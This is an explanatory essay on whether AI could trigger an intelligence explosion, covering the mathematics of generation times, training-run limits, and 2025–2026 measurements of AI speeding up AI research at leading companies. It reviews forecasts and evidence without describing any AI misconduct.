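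Temporary spurts of growth are likely. Suppose that training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI improves the algorithm for only one of them. Making that stage a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by almost half. After that, even a perfect algorithm for that stage would save almost nothing more. An algorithm may also have a natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed.

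Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. To tell whether a spurt of such improvements was the start of an explosion, observers would need to know whether AI was also improving the parts of the process that it had not yet made easy, though they might reasonably conclude from the spurt alone that an explosion had started.

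The core loop also needs only a narrow capability, finding better algorithms, so the broad capability useful in the rest of the economy could lag far behind. AI might get extremely good at speeding up its own training, and at mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven progress is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all areas. They add that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn new subjects from very few examples, which would quickly make progress broad.

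All of this assumes a fixed number of chips. But more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. These economic loops add to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if software alone were not enough. They are slower, however, and AI companies still get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Local opposition can also block data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

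### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether the loop is already strong enough. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Research effort then has to triple whenever efficiency triples just to keep the growth rate from falling.

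Models trained with three times as much computing score about seven points higher on the ECI, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect. Those seven points must therefore triple research productivity if progress is to sustain itself. They calculate that each point has to raise productivity by at least 15%. (With compounding, the threshold is nearer 17%.)

To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Crossing the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

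The 9% may well be too high. The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated, and it covers only human work, one of the inputs to research. But 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising and don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

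The threshold is just as uncertain. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list estimates of 2.5-fold for large models and tenfold across every stage of development. If nothing else changes, the 2.5-fold estimate would raise the threshold to about 20% a point, and the tenfold estimate would lower it to about 8%, already below the estimated gain of 9%. The calculation is therefore a better guide to what companies should measure than to how close an explosion is. The most useful missing figures are how fast efficiency grows inside the companies and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

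It also assumes that better algorithms are as good as more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found in a 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that algorithmic improvements had mostly helped large models. In an extreme case, an improvement works only if the company has enough computing power to use it. Capability would then stop rising once the algorithms needed more computing power than the company had, however many AI researchers were looking for better algorithms.

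### The case that AI could overcome these obstacles

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible despite all these obstacles. Their paper, published in September 2026, has 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and Davidson, Eth and Samuel Hammond, who had argued against explosive economic growth. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic also took part, and that the group considers an explosion far from certain.

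Chan and colleagues start by estimating how many researchers AI could supply. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing to run than today's models, and that the company would use all of its computing for research rather than for customers.

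Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. They suggest that a much larger workforce could therefore speed it up. This inference is reasonable for a moderate increase but not for an enormous one. In the formula from Davidson's essay, with equal weight on labour and computing, a tenth of the researchers would make progress 3.6 times slower, ten times as many would make it 2.8 times faster, and a million times as many would make it only 24 times faster.

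Chan and colleagues regard the estimates of r as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, and they call the evidence on experiments mixed. They also consider a shortage of training data, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. However, models can learn from their own attempts instead when results are easy to check. This is true of much AI research, because an AI can change a training program and measure the result. A data shortage is therefore more likely to limit the breadth of an explosion than to prevent one in AI research.

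Some research tasks may be very hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and others, which finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are not automated. Chan and colleagues admit that this result comes from a model, and that nobody has good data on which tasks would remain unautomated or for how long. They claim only that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion and that it fits the existing evidence. They make a good case that an explosion is possible, but a much weaker one that it is likely. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think that newer systems are probably getting close.

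The last obstacle they discuss is training time. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and a larger workforce can't simply speed this up. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training, or find ways to train the next one with less computing, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. The standard equation ignores this delay. In the example where r is 1.2 and efficiency first doubles in six months, the first six doublings take just over two years and raise efficiency 64-fold. The seventh takes only three months, and each later doubling would have to take less time than it now takes to train a single leading model.

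## 2026: Why the length of a generation matters

The standard equation ignores the time it takes to find each improvement, train a new system and put it to work before it can help find the next improvement. In August 2026 Ord showed that this delay determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date, even in theory. It also affects how fast an intelligence explosion could become, which matters more in practice.

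### Growth in steps

Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough. A generation of AI can take months or years, which is too long to ignore.

If Aₙ is capability after n generations, the step-by-step version of dA/dt = f(A) is

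Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(A) is now the gain from a whole generation. Suppose that f(A) = A², that A starts at 1 and that every generation takes a year. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. In steps, A is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes three million in the fifth year. After ten years it has more than 200 digits, but it is still finite.

If every generation takes the same amount of time, intelligence stays finite at any given date, whatever rule determines the gains. Only a finite number of generations fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

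### The singularity theorem

Ord then lets the length of a generation vary. Tₙ is the time that the nth generation takes, and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability it brings. The theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the gener
ation times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and their finite gains can't make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many generations. Ord calls the requirement that the times have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.

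Even huge gains in each generation can't make growth infinite in a finite time if the generations shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n of the time the first one took, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, A has more than 600 digits after just over two years. But A is still finite at every date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total.

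In another example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 101 years, but it rises by only about 10 in the first nine and a half years. Singular growth can therefore be far slower than non-singular growth over any period that people care about. The theorem reliably describes what happens in the limit, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over the next few years.

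### A minimum generation time

Suppose that capability doubles in every generation, that the first generation takes 12 months, and that each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many generations is

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Capability therefore becomes infinite after five years. But this requires the twentieth generation to take about five days and the fortieth less than an hour and a half.

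If no generation can take less than two months, the first nine generations are unaffected. The tenth, which would have taken 1.6 months, takes two, as does every generation after it. Capability then doubles six times a year. This 64-fold annual growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential. The table gives capability as a multiple of its starting level.

| Months | No minimum | Two-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
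|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| 56 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 128 |
| 59 | 262,144 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 60 | Infinite | 8,192 | 256 |
| 72 | Infinite | 524,288 | 1,024 |

If each generation takes at least six months, growth settles at only fourfold a year. The length of the minimum therefore matters a great deal, even though any minimum prevents intelligence from becoming infinite in a finite time.

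Growth settles at an exponential rate here because each generation doubles capability. If each generation instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If each multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential, but capability would not become infinite in a finite time.

None of this makes an explosion safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

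### How long generations take now

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can help improve itself through many loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.

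The fast loops probably run out of improvements quickly. An AI that keeps rewriting its scaffold might gain something each time, but Ord doubts that it could improve without limit while the underlying model stayed the same. Fast loops therefore tend to fail the theorem's condition on gains, while slow loops tend to fail its condition on time. Singular growth needs a loop that meets both conditions, and nobody has identified one.

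Training is one of the slow steps. In March 2025, when a leading training run took about three months, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between leading models at one to two years. New versions now appear more often. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI documents on GPT-5.6 from July 2026 and on GPT-6 Astra from September. But the time between releases can be much shorter than a generation, because a company can work on several models at once. If each model took a year to make, it could still release one every month.

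Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Companies have therefore been choosing to train for longer to get better models, so the trend doesn't show that shorter runs are impossible. But training time, which is one part of the loop, was not shrinking towards zero.

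Epoch AI expects the lengthening to stop in about 2027, when runs reach roughly nine months. A company that starts training early gets more training time, but it commits itself to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, the best length for a run is

1/ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is about 4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If AI made algorithms improve ten times faster, the same formula would give a best length of about one month. An explosion would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their training runs, though they might not be able to.

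### Ways to shorten training

The simplest way to shorten training is to use better algorithms to save time. When a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought uses this choice to estimate how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. Its rough central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one of the doublings to halve its training time. Forethought concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration slightly but not stop it.

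The effect is larger if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which efficiency at first doubles about once a month. In one case, three doublings of efficiency double the pace of research. Efficiency then reaches infinity in 5 months with no retraining, 10 months if the first training run took 30 days, and 16 months if it took 100 days.

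Forethought's conclusion seems to contradict Ord's, but its calculations include no minimum training time. The estimate of six doublings assumes that a company can keep halving its training runs by spreading the work over more chips. Five halvings would cut a three-month run to less than three days, and ten would cut it to about two hours. The spreadsheet also assumes that training is continuous, so a better algorithm improves the AI immediately. The first few halvings are probably possible, as Forethought assumes, but Ord is almost certainly right that they can't continue forever. Forethought also accepts that progress would reach some limit before becoming infinite, and that retraining would matter much more if companies couldn't spread the work over more chips.

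### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Even in a continuous model, super-exponential growth need not be singular. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and the solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

where A₀ is the starting level. Suppose that A starts at 10 and that its logarithm doubles every year. A is then 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. Each stage multiplies A by a far larger factor than the last but still takes a full year. There are infinitely many such stages ahead, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date.

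To test any other equation of this kind, Ord adds up the time that each small rise in A takes:

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ upwards

If f(A) is A², this total is finite, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If f(A) is A log A, the total is infinite.

An equation like this could describe AI research if each researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues. The A would come from the number of AI researchers, and the log A from the benefit each one got from the others. Ord admits that this is a narrow possibility in a continuous model, since duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push growth below the required rate. It is much less narrow in a model with steps, because if generations have a minimum length, any super-exponential growth has to be non-singular.

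Rising growth rates are not evidence of a coming singularity. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, capability after t months is roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²). It rises about 150-fold in ten months and almost 500-million-fold in twenty, but it is finite at every date.

In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues followed up Ord's work with *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They added a fixed delay to the research-effort equation that Chan and colleagues use. In their version, new ideas get harder to find as soon as efficiency rises, but better AI joins the workforce only after the delay. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, prevents the model from reaching infinity.

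If the delay is three months, earlier progress has already determined which AI researchers can work during the next three months. Their number is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same argument applies to each later three-month period. With the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, efficiency would reach infinity in less than 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay, efficiency stays finite, and its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A log A produces the same type of growth.

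The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately. This exception has little physical meaning, because even a change to an AI's instructions takes time to write and test. But a delay of a few seconds would hardly slow anything down, so the length of the delay matters much more than its existence. Chan and colleagues refer readers to Ord's paper for the theory of these delays but leave the delays out of their own estimate of how fast progress could accelerate.

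### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord describes a plausible path for an explosion, assuming that each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

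In the example with a two-month minimum, the machine-paced phase begins after about 52 months. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level and growth didn't slow down, capability would reach the ceiling less than two years later, so the fastest phase of an explosion could be short.

Besides the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.
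- Resources may limit how much intelligence anyone can build. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Training data may leave out essential information, such as knowledge that people find hard to put into words or that depends on context.

A limit on intelligence itself would still allow AI to go far beyond human ability, but a weakness in the AI that began the process could stop progress close to human level. Intelligence explosions might also end at different levels, depending on the technology that began them. A new kind of chip or algorithm could raise some of these limits, though developing one might take much longer than a generation of software. Ord suggests that a system could also stall because its own size and complexity become too hard to manage.

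### Measures that go to infinity harmlessly

An AI's average time between failures can become infinite merely because its reliability has reached 100%. A similar problem arose with black holes. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing can escape. Decades later, physicists established that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing physical becomes infinite there. But the infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

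Ord applies the warning to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task takes a skilled person. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. An infinite time horizon would also not imply that generations were getting shorter, since it measures the length of tasks rather than the speed of research. The measure is also limited in practice, because the longest tasks in the test take people only 16 hours.

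Efficiency has a similar weakness. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce an AI that excels at work whose quality is hard to score. Efficiency could then go to infinity in a mathematical model while the AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

The choice between a measure and its logarithm matters less here than it does for exponential growth. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, log A does too, so growth is singular on both scales. It can't be singular on a scale that has a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers.

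### What to measure instead

Measurements over a limited period can't determine whether growth is singular, because the theorem's conditions depend on every later generation. Ord treats signs of strong feedback as limited evidence for an explosion, since the feedback could weaken later.

Chance adds to the difficulty. Li and colleagues built a version of the model without a delay, in which improvements arrive at random times, and used the same central estimates to calculate when efficiency would reach infinity. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, the middle 90% of outcomes fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. In the doubling case, an observer would need to see about nine improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% risk of error. By then, only about 9% of the expected time would be left. This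 observer also has unrealistic advantages, such as knowing the initial pace and exactly how quickly it would rise.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. In the example with a two-month minimum, growth figures alone couldn't distinguish that case from the singular one for more than four years, because capability is the same in both. But a company that knew it could never produce a successor in less than two months could rule out the singular case from the beginning.

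## 2025 to December 2026: Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In late 2026, evidence from inside three leading AI companies seemed to conflict. METR, which had tracked the pace of discovery in August, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI reported that its AI agents were completing almost half of certain research tasks without help. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. These are the first direct measurements of whether each generation of AI speeds up the next. Earlier writers had to defend that claim with evidence about brains, chips and population.

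### The productivity of individual researchers

In one of the first careful experiments, in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) judged that AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but called its new data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

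Company records suggest a larger change. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that each implied researchers were more than twice as productive. The calculation, which some of Kwa's colleagues dispute, assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier.

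Such figures are hard to interpret because gains in speed can differ from gains in value, as METR (2026) explained in a survey published in May. For example, an engineer might use AI to produce twenty charts in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. That looks like a week saved, but without AI the engineer might have made only the two charts that mattered. Gains in speed can also understate the benefit, since AI may make more valuable work possible.

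Even a perfect measure of productivity wouldn't establish how fast AI is improving, because an engineer who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for experiments, which may fail. METR therefore looked at the models themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training computation, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff.

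METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
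| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR got the range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

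METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the later rise look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One interviewee said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

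The 80% is therefore much less secure than the 1.9. Outsiders can at least dispute the benchmark scores, but METR's reasons for crediting AI are largely secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

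METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also wanted to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the project midway.

The AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. It is a poor measure of how well models choose good research questions or notice that an experiment was misconceived. Models also score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR had made.

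In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

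The test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is that progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has passed it. She may be right, but METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Measuring against a faster period would give a smaller speedup.

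### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, measured by growth in effective computing power, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows 11.25-fold a year, with a factor of 3.75 coming from computing power and 3 from algorithms. Twice that pace would be 11.25², or about 127-fold, a year. If computing power still grows only 3.75-fold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow about 34-fold instead of 3-fold, which is 3.2 times as many doublings a year.

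Cotra uses slightly different figures and settles on two to three times as fast, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in research. With a fixed supply of experiments, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive for that speedup.

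This is only enough to reach the new pace. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so productivity has to keep rising to maintain it. If the returns to research effort (r) are 1, research effort would eventually have to grow 34-fold a year to sustain 34-fold growth in efficiency, but sixfold growth would be enough if r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models. Because the acceleration has already lasted for months, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers are now about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

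Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, since people voted by adding emoji to a message. The agreement also depends on her assumption about experiments. If labour counts for a third of research, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, it would have to become 8 to 27 times as productive to explain the acceleration, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. Needing such a large increase would be a reason to suspect that AI was causing less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

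### One speed-up or a rising speed

The AECI is roughly logarithmic, so a straight line on it represents exponential growth in effective computing power. A doubling in speed makes the line steeper, which means faster exponential growth but not yet an intelligence explosion. Growth is super-exponential only if the line keeps getting steeper.

The table compares three ways an index that used to rise 15 points a year could rise 30 points the next year.

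| What changes | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump of 15 points, then the old speed | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| One rise in speed, to 30 points a year | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| A speed that keeps rising | 11 | 30 | 56 | 90 |

All three give the same total after a year, so "twice as much progress in the last year" describes any of them. In the second year, they add 15, 30 and 60 points.

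Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump was a reasonable reading of the public data alone, since Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors and progress could have been equally fast before and after the jump.

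The data don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller rise in speed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also matched the data well. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to give Anthropic time to benefit from using the model, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay also notes that the error bars are large, and that one of the researchers METR quotes favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

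nostalgebraist, in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment appeared, proposes a specific alternative. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as they were at the start. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of the same training method a year later.

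This is the best public alternative explanation, and it would account for much of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. If other developers had already sped up before October 2025, including them raises the earlier rate and reduces the apparent change. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain as well why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR attributes that mostly to AI, based on evidence it couldn't publish.

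The data therefore support one rise in speed but don't establish that the speed keeps rising, because a year is too short and the newest models are too few. There are hints of a further rise. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old speed only recently. If METR is right that AI's share of the acceleration has grown, AI's contribution has been increasing even if the total speedup has stayed flat.

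Cotra expects the gains to compound, because better models should speed up researchers still more, and a simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the details of the bottlenecks are redacted, and by Cotra's own argument compounding is hard, since productivity has to keep growing quickly just to maintain the present pace.

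Combining companies' revenue can also create a false impression of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. This effect fades once Anthropic accounts for most of the revenue.

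### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

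The share of tasks that agents complete doubled in only seven months, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks are typical of all research work and the agents' successes take no human time, researchers have to do only 54% of their old work, so the same staff can get through about 1.85 times as much. If labour counts for a third of research and the supply of experiments is fixed, research then speeds up by only about 23%. The true effect could be smaller, because researchers probably give agents the tasks that agents do well, or larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone.

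Google DeepMind looked at its models' progress, as METR had done at Anthropic. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

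About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, seemed to take a different view. In an interview that The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. AI can do a large and growing part of the research while progress stays steady, if the research gets harder at the same rate. In that case, progress would have slowed without AI. AI could also help a company release models more often without making capability rise faster. The October report described the past, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking after another generation of tools had come into use. He also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, so his remark is weaker evidence than the index.

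All three companies' accounts could be right. OpenAI reported what its agents could do, and agents with those abilities might speed up research by a quarter without clearly changing the trend. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each measured progress against their own past, and a company that was late to adopt a training method would see a larger improvement than one that already used it. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively, or rely more on the kinds of research that AI does well. The companies use different indexes and periods, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the difference in their results is real. If AI is causing Anthropic's acceleration, the other companies should see something similar once they have equally capable models and use them as heavily.

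### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the clearest forecast to compare with these measurements. In its scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, as predicted, but its annual revenue rate of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

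The result again depended on the baseline. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, was growing 1.04 times as fast as in the group's central model but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario sets in 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In July, they raised the figure from 65% to about 75% after a preliminary look at new data.

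Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then changed their minds because of METR's assessment. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The figure follows from METR's numbers. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above it, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, which makes 1.72 when added to the original 1. Treating the speed-up as a product of two factors gives almost the same answer, because 1.9 to the power of 0.8 is 1.67.

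Both inputs are uncertain. If AI still accounts for 80% of the gain, METR's low figure of 1.3 would give an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.24, while its high figure of 3 would give 2.6. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, so the low-end result would be in line with what Greenblatt expected.

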